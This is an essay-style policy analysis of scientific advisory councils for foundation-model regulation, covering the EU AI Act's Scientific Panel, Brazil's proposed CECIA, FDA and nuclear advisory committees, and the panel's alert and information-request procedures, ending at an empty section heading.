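# A scientific advisory council for foundation-model regulation: powers, membership, independence and the use of industry expertise

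## The problem a scientific council is meant to solve, and the proposals so far

A scientific advisory council for foundation-model regulation is a standing body of independent experts from outside the AI companies that advises or checks the public authority overseeing large AI models. The best-developed example is the European Union's Scientific Panel. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 under Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Brazil's government has proposed a similar committee. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power have worked with outside scientific committees for decades. The argument for such a body in AI starts with the fact that only a small number of companies build the models, and people outside those companies can find out little about them.

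### What the provider knows

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's chronology of the 2023 EU negotiations, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, defined it as a large model, trained on a large amount of data, that can "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". These tasks include producing text, images or computer code. EU law now calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. The provider of a model is the company or body that develops it and places it on the market.

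A foundation model can do many jobs because developers train it to predict parts of an enormous body of text, pictures or code from other parts, rather than giving it labelled examples of one job. Unrelated firms can then build a customer-service chatbot and a programming tool on the same model, and a fault in the model can appear in both. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) argued in late 2023 that putting all the legal duties on these downstream firms would be short-sighted, since model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts.

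The documents that EU negotiators wanted providers to write show what information outsiders lack. They are listed in an annex to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November 2023. The list covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the computing power used in training, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the results of tests, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. An official can learn almost none of this by typing questions into the finished product. Stanford CRFM argued that "we cannot govern what we cannot see", after its Foundation Model Transparency Index had found "pervasive opacity" across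 the industry.

The provider's own knowledge has gaps too. The Spanish presidency's draft defined the riskiest models partly by the possibility that nobody knows or understands their outputs at release. But besides its documents, the provider has the means to find out more. Its staff can examine the model's internals, retrain it, run thousands of tests and watch how customers use it. A regulator without those means learns only what its officials think to ask about.

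This makes the regulator dependent on the provider at almost every step. Under the November 2023 draft, a provider had to tell the Commission within two weeks that its model met the conditions for stricter rules. One condition was the amount of computing power used in training, which the provider measured itself. The provider also wrote the technical documentation and ran the evaluations, and the Commission could invite it to help draw up the codes of practice it would later use to show compliance. The Commission could demand more information or test the model itself, but someone first had to suspect that something was missing.

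Even the cost of regulation is hard to establish from outside the companies. Providers complained in 2023 that the proposed rules would cost too much, but Stanford CRFM, a university research group, observed that their views on cost could not be separated from their interest in lighter rules. The group made its own informal estimate of the cost of each disclosure, excluding legal fees. It rated most disclosures as minimal cost, because companies already record the information for their own purposes, and found "some cost" in describing data sources, summarising the data and explaining risks. It could not confidently estimate the cost of the stricter duties on high-impact models.

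### Capture by money and capture by information

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), University of Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can subsidise an industry, keep newcomers out, hold back rival products and fix prices, which firms cannot easily do for themselves. In return, the industry offers votes, campaign money and other political help. It tends to prevail over the public because its stake is concentrated. If a rule earns ten firms many millions and costs each household a few dollars a year, the firms will follow every draft, but the households will probably never hear of it.

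Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers ran many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

In this account the official may know which rule would serve the public and choose another because it pays. Dependence on information can mislead even an honest official. Someone who has seen only the provider's tests, in the provider's vocabulary, with the provider's explanation of what counts as a serious result, may sincerely reach the provider's conclusion. The two problems are hard to tell apart from outside, since both end in decisions that suit the industry, but they call for different remedies. Bans on gifts and limits on moving between agency and company address financial motives, but an incorruptible official whose only evidence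 about a model came from the firm that sells it would still need a second source.

A scientific council is meant to give regulators a second source of expertise besides the companies. If its members rely on those same companies for grants, computing power or future jobs, the companies regain financial influence over the advice. But members with no ties to the companies may know too little about current models to correct anyone. Independence and up-to-date knowledge are harder to combine here than in a field where universities can build and study the product on their own, and much of the debate over council design is about how much of one to give up for the other.

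### Four kinds of body, and what "supervise" means

People debating AI oversight often confuse bodies that have different members and do different work. The EU's law and the Brazilian government's bill of December 2025 include most of them as separate bodies.

| Body | Who sits on it | Main work | In the EU | In Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Public officials | Demands information, investigates, imposes penalties | AI Office, inside the Commission | Data protection agency (ANPD) and sector regulators |
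| Scientific council | Experts chosen for their knowledge | Gives scientific judgement and, in some designs, warnings | Scientific Panel | Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA) |
| Stakeholder forum | People who speak for companies, civil society or other interests | Explains how rules affect those interests | Advisory Forum | Committee on AI Regulation and Innovation (CRIA) |
| Technical testing institute | Technical staff with laboratories and computers | Runs tests and produces new evidence | AI testing support structures | No separate institute; government may fund testing infrastructure |

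Confusing the council with the forum does the most harm. A company's representative belongs in a forum, where everyone understands that the representative is arguing the company's case. On a scientific council, the same person would have a conflict of interest. The Commission filled both EU bodies on the same day, naming 60 independent experts to the panel and 174 people from civil society, academia and industry to the forum, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). Academics can sit on either, which adds to the confusion.

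Councils are harder to separate from testing institutes. An institute produces evidence and a council judges it, but under the Spanish presidency's draft the testing structures would also give "independent technical or scientific advice", and the Commission could appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The EU also has an AI Board of member-state representatives, which coordinates national governments and is easy to mistake for an expert body because it also gives opinions.

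Calls for scientists to "supervise" AI leave open how much power they would have. A council that advises answers the regulator's questions, and the regulator may ignore the answers. A council that checks can act without being asked, by raising an alarm or publishing its disagreement, so that any failure by the regulator to respond is visible. A council that decides takes the regulator's place on some matters. For instance, a 2023 proposal in the journal *Nature* would have had a scientific body grant or refuse certificates for generative AI. The EU's panel mainly advises, but it can also check the AI Office by issuing a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a model. More power would make the scientists harder to ignore but, by Stigler's reasoning, would also give industry more reason to capture them.

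### How the panel entered EU law

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no rules on foundation models. The European Parliament added the term to the text in June 2023, along with duties for every provider. On 24 October 2023, at a trilogue (a negotiating round between Parliament, Council and Commission), the parties moved towards a tiered scheme that would put the heavier duties only on the most powerful models, most of which came from companies outside Europe.

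Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and wrote the compromise texts, circulated a list of duties on 5 November and a plan for enforcing them on 7 November. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, says the Commission would have exclusive powers to investigate compliance with certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, to demand access to a model, and to order compliance or impose sanctions. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* describes a scientific panel alongside the AI Office that would maintain contact with the scientific community, advise on high-impact models and monitor safety.

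Two days later the talks came close to breaking down. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November, several governments, above all France, Germany and Italy, turned against binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", under which companies would follow a code of conduct instead of facing legal duties and sanctions.

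Taylor Wessing attributes the change to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared that strict rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. If that is right, a few firms with a great deal at stake persuaded three governments, much as Stigler would predict. But a government can want a domestic AI industry for its own reasons, without anyone having bought its support. Businesses also disagreed with one another. Stanford CRFM recorded that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models, while developers within the trade association DigitalEurope argued against the two tiers. Civil-society groups and prominent academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also wanted binding rules.

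Stanford CRFM's proposed compromise shows why expert advice became part of the negotiations. The group wanted the law to let the AI Office set the threshold for the stricter tier, since the Office could consult outside experts and change the threshold quickly. Officials with that power would need advice on when to make changes. The group was wary of giving the job to standards bodies, where a few industry participants may do most of the work.

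On 19 November the Commission offered a softer text. It kept the tiers, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and relied on non-binding codes of practice without mentioning sanctions. Negotiators met on 21 November but did not reach a deal. The matter was still blocked after another technical meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

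The Spanish presidency's note of the following day contained draft articles for the panel. The presidency told the other governments that the new enforcement structure would be necessary only if they accepted the new rules on general-purpose models. The panel therefore depended on those rules, since it would have had little to help enforce under pure self-regulation.

Under the draft, the Commission would select the experts and, after consulting the AI Board, decide how many it needed. Members would have to be independent of any provider, take instructions from nobody and publicly declare any interests that might affect their judgement. They would help develop ways to evaluate models, advise on which models carried systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), and alert the AI Office when they had reason to suspect such a risk. After an alert, the Commission "may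 exercise" its powers once it has informed the Board, but it would not have to. The panel could request company information only through the Commission, which could refuse.

The result gave both camps part of what they wanted. Providers would have legal duties, and the Commission could fine them. But providers could show compliance by following an approved code of practice that they had helped to write, which was a concession to the advocates of self-regulation. This strengthens the case for a panel, because outside assessment of the codes matters more when companies help to write them.

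Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with the panel in Article 68. The November draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but the final Act lowered the threshold to 10^25. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that this threshold was already becoming outdated, because developers were getting more capability out of smaller models. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as systemically risky, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel. Novelli and colleagues expect providers to contest such decisions, possibly up to the EU's Court of Justice, and note that wealthy companies could use these challenges to delay the stricter rules.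 An alert would then need to withstand scrutiny from the provider's own experts, who know the model better than anyone on the panel.

### From Article 68 to a working panel

The Commission took much longer to set up the panel than the negotiators had taken to agree on it. In March 2025 it adopted Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which contains the detailed arrangements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the search for members on 16 June 2025, offering 60 places for a renewable term of 24 months. Applications closed in September, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026.

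Providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the panel that was to help enforce them had no members for the next ten months. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines, began in August 2026, two months after the appointments, which left the panel little time to organise itself. More than two and a half years passed between the Spanish proposal and the appointment of the first members.

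### Brazil's committee of experts and scientists

Outside Europe, California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to create a Board of Frontier Models, but the governor vetoed it. Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, was first planned around a central authority. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that senators abandoned this in mid-2024 for a system built on existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, health products and banking. Businesses in several industries had pressed for the change to avoid concentrating power in a new agency. The rapporteur also removed protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. Zanatta and Rielli, whose organisation had contributed to the original draft, still welcomed the final committee text. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and it is still before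 Congress.

A year later, on 8 December 2025, the president sent Congress a separate bill on how the regulatory system would work. Marques Junior (2025), director of committees at the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, submitted the text for legal review four days later. Under the bill, a council of up to five ministers and the head of the data protection agency, the ANPD, would set national policy. Two committees would advise it. CRIA would represent civil society and productive sectors, especially the firms that use AI and the people it affects. CECIA, the Comitê de Especialistas e Cientistas de Inteligência Artificial, would consist of experts and scientists of recognised knowledge or experience, "com independência em relação aos setores regulados" (with independence from the regulated sectors).

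Brazil's wording could cover more organisations than the EU's. The EU's November 2023 draft called for independence from AI providers, while Brazil's regulated sectors may also include banks, hospitals and telephone companies that only use AI. Under the article that creates CECIA, the federal executive chooses the members.

CECIA's powers are much weaker than the EU panel's. The bill gives both committees the same tasks: contributing to policy, suggesting actions, holding meetings and debates, spreading knowledge of AI among the public, and giving the rest of the system technical and scientific advice. None of these tasks resembles a qualified alert. Only the ministers' council, the ANPD and the sector regulators may formally propose a new category of high-risk use, and the ANPD and the sector regulators designate general-purpose models as materially important. A scientist on CECIA who thought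 a model was dangerous could do little more than urge these bodies to act.

CECIA has one modest means of influence. Before the ANPD issues general rules, it must consult the bodies in the system, which on a plain reading include CECIA, and it must publish its analysis of their contributions together with its assessment of the rule's impact. The contributions do not bind the agency, but it could not silently ignore them.

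The main bill has stalled in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur had not finished the report and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, after the elections (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). CECIA does not legally exist or have any members until Congress acts.

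## How much authority to give the council

Lawmakers could give a scientific council much more power than the EU's panel has or Brazil's committee would have. The table lists the options from weakest to strongest and shows who in each case would be accountable to parliament, the courts and the public for the final decision.

| Authority | What the council can do | Who answers for the decision | Example |
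|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on request | Answers the questions that the regulator chooses to ask | Regulator | Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Opinion on its own initiative | Picks its own subjects | Regulator, including for doing nothing | US reactor safeguards committee, though the regulator plans to withdraw this power |
| Formal alert | Sends a reasoned warning through a legal procedure | Regulator | The EU panel's qualified alert |
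| Mandatory review | Reports before the regulator may decide | Regulator, with the council's report on the record | US reactor safeguards committee, for new reactors |
| Approval of rules | Blocks a rule by withholding consent | Regulator and council together | Board of Frontier Models in California's vetoed 2024 bill |
| Certification | Grants or refuses a model's certificate | Council | The 2023 proposal in *Nature* |

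At every level of authority up to mandatory review, the regulator makes the decision. The levels differ in who chooses the subject of the council's advice and whether the regulator can act before hearing it.

Giving the council power to approve rules gives it a veto, which blurs responsibility. If a model does harm that a rejected rule would have prevented, the regulator can blame the council for rejecting it, and the council can reply that the draft was poor. Having the council certify models makes responsibility clearer, but its scientists must then defend their decisions against providers' lawyers when they refuse a certificate, and against anyone harmed by a model they certified.

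A council with no legal power beyond giving opinions could still have a great deal of influence if the regulator nearly always followed them. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly at the FDA.

### Advice on request at the FDA

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it can convene an advisory committee made up mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, with some representatives of patients, consumers or industry. Permanent members usually serve for several years, while temporary voting members join particular meetings because of their expertise (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). The FDA writes the questions, and members discuss them, almost always in public. Members usually vote, but the vote does not bind the agency.

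Two research teams have compared these votes with what the FDA did next. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered all the agency's committees from 2008 to 2015. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA held 759 meetings in that period, 404 of which included voting questions. The first study analysed 376 of them and found that the FDA's final action went against the committee 22% of the time. In three quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

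Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. Of the 409 advisory committee meetings they collected, 298 had a vote that could be compared with an FDA action. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of these, or 88%. The rate hardly varied between first approvals (182 of 207), new uses for approved drugs (51 of 57) and safety measures (23 of 26). When the FDA disagreed with its advisers on a first approval, it was usually more lenient. In 20 of 25 such cases, it approved a drug the committee had voted against.

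Most of the apparent contradiction between the two studies about whether the FDA or its committees are stricter comes from how long the researchers followed each case. Zhang and colleagues followed each case for one year. Daval and colleagues followed theirs until November 2022, which could be more than a decade after the vote. They also reported one-year figures for first approvals. After one year, the FDA had not yet approved 22 drugs that had won a favourable vote, and had approved 8 that had lost one. The FDA was therefore stricter in 73% of the disagreements, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. Over the following years it approved most of the 22, along with more of the drugs that committees had opposed. New evidence may have justified many of those later approvals, so they do not all count as overruling the committee.

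### Influence or agreement

Much of the 88% match could arise by chance, because committees and the FDA both favour approval more often than not. In the one-year figures for first approvals, committees favoured 69% of the drugs and the FDA approved 63%. If the two had decided independently, they would have agreed about 55% of the time (0.69 × 0.63 for a shared yes, plus 0.31 × 0.37 for a shared no). They actually agreed 86% of the time, so the votes and decisions are clearly related, but the votes may not have influenced the decisions.

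Daval and colleagues offer three explanations. The advisers may persuade the FDA. They may merely predict what it was going to do anyway, which would be unsurprising when both have read the same clinical trials. Or the FDA, which decides when to call a meeting and what to ask, may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants.

Other findings in the two studies fit more than one of these explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from its advisers more often when the committee was divided. A split vote may be less persuasive, or it may just reflect a close case, on which any two groups of experts might differ. Daval and colleagues found eight drugs on which a committee voted twice. For six of them, the committee first voted no and later voted yes, and the FDA approved the drug only after the second vote. The FDA may have been following the committee, or new data between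 the meetings could have changed the minds of both.

To measure the committees' influence, a researcher would need to know what FDA staff intended to do before each meeting and how often they changed course afterwards. Both teams compared votes only with final actions, so they could not detect a change of mind. Their figures show that the FDA rarely ends up at odds with its committees, but they are weak evidence that it would have decided differently without their advice.

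The 88% also covers only the cases that the FDA chose to bring to a committee, and the FDA now brings fewer. Drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A scoping review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the pattern as strategic, saying that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but meeting counts cannot establish a motive. Daval and colleagues mention other possible explanations: the time and effort that meetings take, greater reliance on internal reviews, and disruption from COVID-19.

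### Mandatory review of nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, cannot stop consulting its scientific advisers, because Congress wrote the duties of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) into law. The committee's forerunner dates from 1947, when the physicist Edward Teller became its chairman. Teller compared it to a traffic cop, necessary but unpopular, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS.

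At first the committee's advice had no legal force and did not have to be published. In 1956 its members doubted that there was enough evidence that the Fermi reactor, an experimental design planned for near Detroit, would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a construction permit anyway and did not publish their report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act and making its reports on licence applications public.

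Under the Act, the ACRS must review each application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. NRC staff assess the application, and the committee examines the safety case and reports its conclusions in a letter to the Commission. The letter becomes part of the public record, apart from any classified material. The commissioners may still license a reactor that the committee has criticised, but they remain answerable for the decision, and the letter is evidence that they were warned.

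A drawback of mandatory review is that it fills the committee's time with whatever applicants submit. The NRC's *Task V.C* records that, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the agency planned to strengthen the ACRS by asking Congress to stop requiring the committee to review every application. A committee without that requirement can concentrate on the applications that worry it. Congress left the core duty in the Act, but in April 1981 the NRC changed its regulations so that the committee could take part in writing safety rules.

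Over time, NRC regulations gave the committee much work that the Act did not require. It reviewed every application to extend a reactor's licence and, every three years, the NRC's whole programme of safety research. It could start general studies without being asked. If it recommended a new rule, the Commission had to respond within 90 days.

President Trump reversed this expansion in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order directs the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* identifies that minimum as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The Commission may still refer other matters to the committee.

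The order became the subject of a political dispute in 2026. In July, Democrats objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026). In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which senators asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, to explain the ACRS's role in 27 rule changes that the agency was making under the order.

On 17 November the NRC published a rule that reduces the committee's work. It will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The rule ends the automatic review of licence renewals, of which 85 are coming up, and requires the committee to get the Commission's approval before starting general studies of its own. Emergency planning outside the plant, physical security and routine radiation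 protection also fall outside the committee's remit. These details come from *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), in an investment newsletter that welcomes the change.

Nieh argues that the committee's expertise should go where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Gayed more bluntly calls the committee a "mandatory second regulator" that repeated work the NRC's full-time staff had already done.

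By the NRC's own estimates, however, the renewal reviews seem to have taken little time or money. Gayed reports a saving of 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal. Those hours are about two weeks of one person's work, for a decision that lets a reactor run for another 20 years. Most of the estimated saving, 73,100 hours, comes from ending the research reviews. If the renewal reviews were a serious burden, it must have been because they delayed the licence, by months according to Gayed, rather than because of the work involved.

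Focusing on novelty also risks overlooking old reactors, which can become dangerous in familiar ways. An AI council would run the same risk if it examined each new family of models but not the updates to models already in wide use.

### Certification by scientists

Mandatory review only works if there is a decision to review. In the United States, a reactor needs a licence and a drug needs approval, but a provider can release a general-purpose model in the EU without the AI Office's permission. Certification would create such a decision and have scientists make it.

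In *Living guidelines for generative AI* (*Nature*, October 2023), Bockting, van Dis and colleagues called for an independent scientific body to test and certify generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, before it damages science and public trust. "Living" guidelines are ones that experts keep revising as the evidence changes, as they do in medicine. Generative AI can damage science because a system that writes fluent but false text can put invented findings and references into the literature, which gives readers reason to doubt the genuine ones too.

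There is a good argument for giving this job to a separate body, because providers test their own models and profit from reassuring results. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) describes companies' self-audits as voluntary and often ignored. A scientific certifier would produce its own evidence and could act on it without relying on a regulator.

To do this well, the certifier would need enough computing power to run the largest models, engineers whom AI companies would also like to hire, and access to models before release. Providers would have to wait for the results. Wrongly refusing a certificate would keep a useful product from the public, and wrongly granting one could be worse than issuing none, because customers would trust it. The proposal also combines the work of a testing institute with that of a council, so the scientists who ran the tests would be judging their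 own results.

Certificates would also go out of date, because providers keep changing their models after release. Requiring a new certificate for every change would make the certifier a bottleneck. Novelli and colleagues suggest a method from medical regulation for handling a similar problem with high-risk AI systems. The developer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the regulator has approved the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new assessment. The method cannot cover unforeseen changes, which for a foundation model may include the most important ones.

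The council could instead leave the testing to others. In aviation, public bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. A scientific council could similarly set the standards for testing models and decide who is competent to apply them. This would be cheaper because the council would need far fewer machines and staff, but it would have to trust auditors who may depend on the providers for their income.

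### The case against binding power

Scientists can estimate how often a model will give a patient dangerous advice or help someone make a weapon. How much of that risk society should accept in return for the model's benefits is a political question, and scientists have no special authority to answer it. Voters cannot remove the members of a scientific council if they dislike the answer. A regulator's officials are unelected too, but ministers or commissioners answer for them to a parliament. When the European Commission changes the thresholds for systemic risk, for example, the European Parliament and the member states can object, as Novelli and colleagues describe.

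Binding power could also let ministers avoid blame for banning a popular product or allowing a dangerous one, because they could say that the scientists decided.

EU law adds another obstacle, the Meroni doctrine, under which an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make policy. The doctrine comes from a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, had left two bodies set up under Belgian private law to run a scheme for sharing the cost of imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a charge under the scheme, and the Court annulled the decision against it. The Court held that delegating wide discretion would transfer responsibility to a body to which the treaties had given none, and upset the balance between the institutions.

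The Court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The judges upheld the power because the legislation set precise conditions for its use and the courts could review each ban.

By that standard, the EU might lawfully give a scientific body the power to certify that a model had passed a fixed test. A power to decide whether a model's benefits justified its systemic risks would be much harder to defend, because it would involve the kind of wide discretion that the Court has refused to let institutions delegate. The Scientific Panel would be an especially weak candidate, since it is not an agency with its own legal personality. Its present advisory role raises no such problem.

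Novelli and colleagues favour keeping some AI work inside the Commission and giving the rest to one or more agencies at arm's length from it. They propose this to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act, not to provide certification, but such an agency could at least hold narrow decision-making powers. The Meroni doctrine, which limits the powers EU institutions can delegate to agencies, applies only in the EU, so lawmakers in Brazil or the United States would have to consult their own constitutions.

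### When the regulator can ignore advice

Supporters of binding power can reply that a regulator is free to ignore advice. The Atomic Energy Commission ignored advice on the Fermi reactor, and the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted against it almost unanimously. But the aducanumab vote was public, and Daval and colleagues say the controversy showed that an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without good reason.

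An agency does itself much less harm by not consulting its council than by overruling it. A few months after the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, the agency authorised one without calling the committee back, so there was no new vote to overrule. Judging by the fall in the number of meetings, councils lose influence more often this way than by being overruled. A requirement to follow committee votes would not prevent this, because the agency could hold fewer votes.

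Mandatory review addresses this weakness without giving scientists the final decision, so it avoids most of the objections to binding power. A law could require the AI Office to obtain the panel's published opinion before classifying a model as systemically risky or closing an investigation that began with a qualified alert. The Office would still make the decision and be accountable for it, and ideally would have to give reasons if it disagreed with the panel.

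Such a requirement is harder to remove if lawmakers put it in statute rather than leave it to the regulator's own rules. The ACRS is losing its reviews of licence renewals because they rested on regulations that the NRC can rewrite. It is keeping its reviews of new reactors because the Atomic Energy Act requires them, and only Congress can change that.

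## How the EU panel raises an alert and obtains information

Articles 90 and 91 of the AI Act give the Scientific Panel two formal powers. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model, and it can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedures. The AI Office may act on a model without consulting the panel, whereas the NRC has to wait for its committee's report on a new reactor.

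### Grounds for an alert

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for carrying systemic risk. The second ground matters most for a model below the Act's computing threshold. When deciding whether to designate a model as carrying systemic risk, the Commission considers factors such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users. After designation, the provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

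"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which is right because the panel's scientists cannot inspect the model themselves. The words "concrete identifiable" are more restrictive. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor would probably not qualify unless the panel could link it to a particular model and kind of harm.

Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission. If at least three of them want to hear evidence from companies or other outsiders, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise a hearing. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so members cannot use a hearing to investigate a provider quietly.

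The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must vote to issue it, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface and can use the same interface to correct or withdraw it.

### What the AI Office does with an alert

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. These allow it to demand information from the provider, evaluate the model, or request corrective measures, including withdrawing the model from the market. If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur (the panel member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise on the measures. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

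The Office can use these powers without an alert. In August 2026 it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). An alert adds a duty to make a decision about a particular model by a deadline.

The Office can put off the deadline by asking the panel for more information at any time before it decides, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may do this. The Office can also meet the deadline by taking the mildest measure available, which is to send the provider a list of questions.

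The Office must give the panel its reasons when it turns down a request for information, and it must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and decided. The regulation imposes neither duty when the Office closes an alert, even though an alert needs more votes and concerns a more serious matter.

The public may never learn that the panel issued an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and other protected material, but it is not explicitly required to publish alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, though the regulation treats the two separately elsewhere. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so complaining in public would be risky for them. The AI Office could therefore close a well-founded alert and face criticism only from the panel, whereas the NRC receives its committee's criticism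 in public.

### Obtaining a provider's documents

The panel cannot write to a provider and demand its test results. A request has to pass through the following steps:

1. Commission staff appoint a rapporteur for a task, in consultation with the panel's chair.
2. At least one third of the panel's members, or 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur explains in writing why the panel needs the information.
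4. The AI Office has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the provider's trade secrets into account. As with an alert, the time does not count until the Office has all the information it wants.
5. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the provider.
6. The rapporteur promises to use the documents only for the stated purpose and describes how the team will keep them confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

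In the written explanation, the rapporteur must show that a refusal would "prevent" the task. It is not enough that the documents would make the work quicker or the conclusion more certain. The rapporteur must also show that the request asks for no more documents, and no more detail, than the task needs, which is hard to do without having seen the documents.

When members start an alert themselves, they may also be unable to request information, because only an appointed rapporteur can do so and the regulation allows but does not require the Commission to appoint one. They might therefore have to build their case from published research, tips from colleagues and their own tests of the finished product.

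Providers have good reason to answer a Commission request fully. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, may see the documents, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but it weakens any later vote on an alert. Even if all three support the alert, they need 28 more votes from colleagues who have not read the evidence and have to trust a summary they cannot check. The regulation does not specify how much of the confidential material the rapporteur may describe to the rest of the panel.

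### The argument for a simple majority

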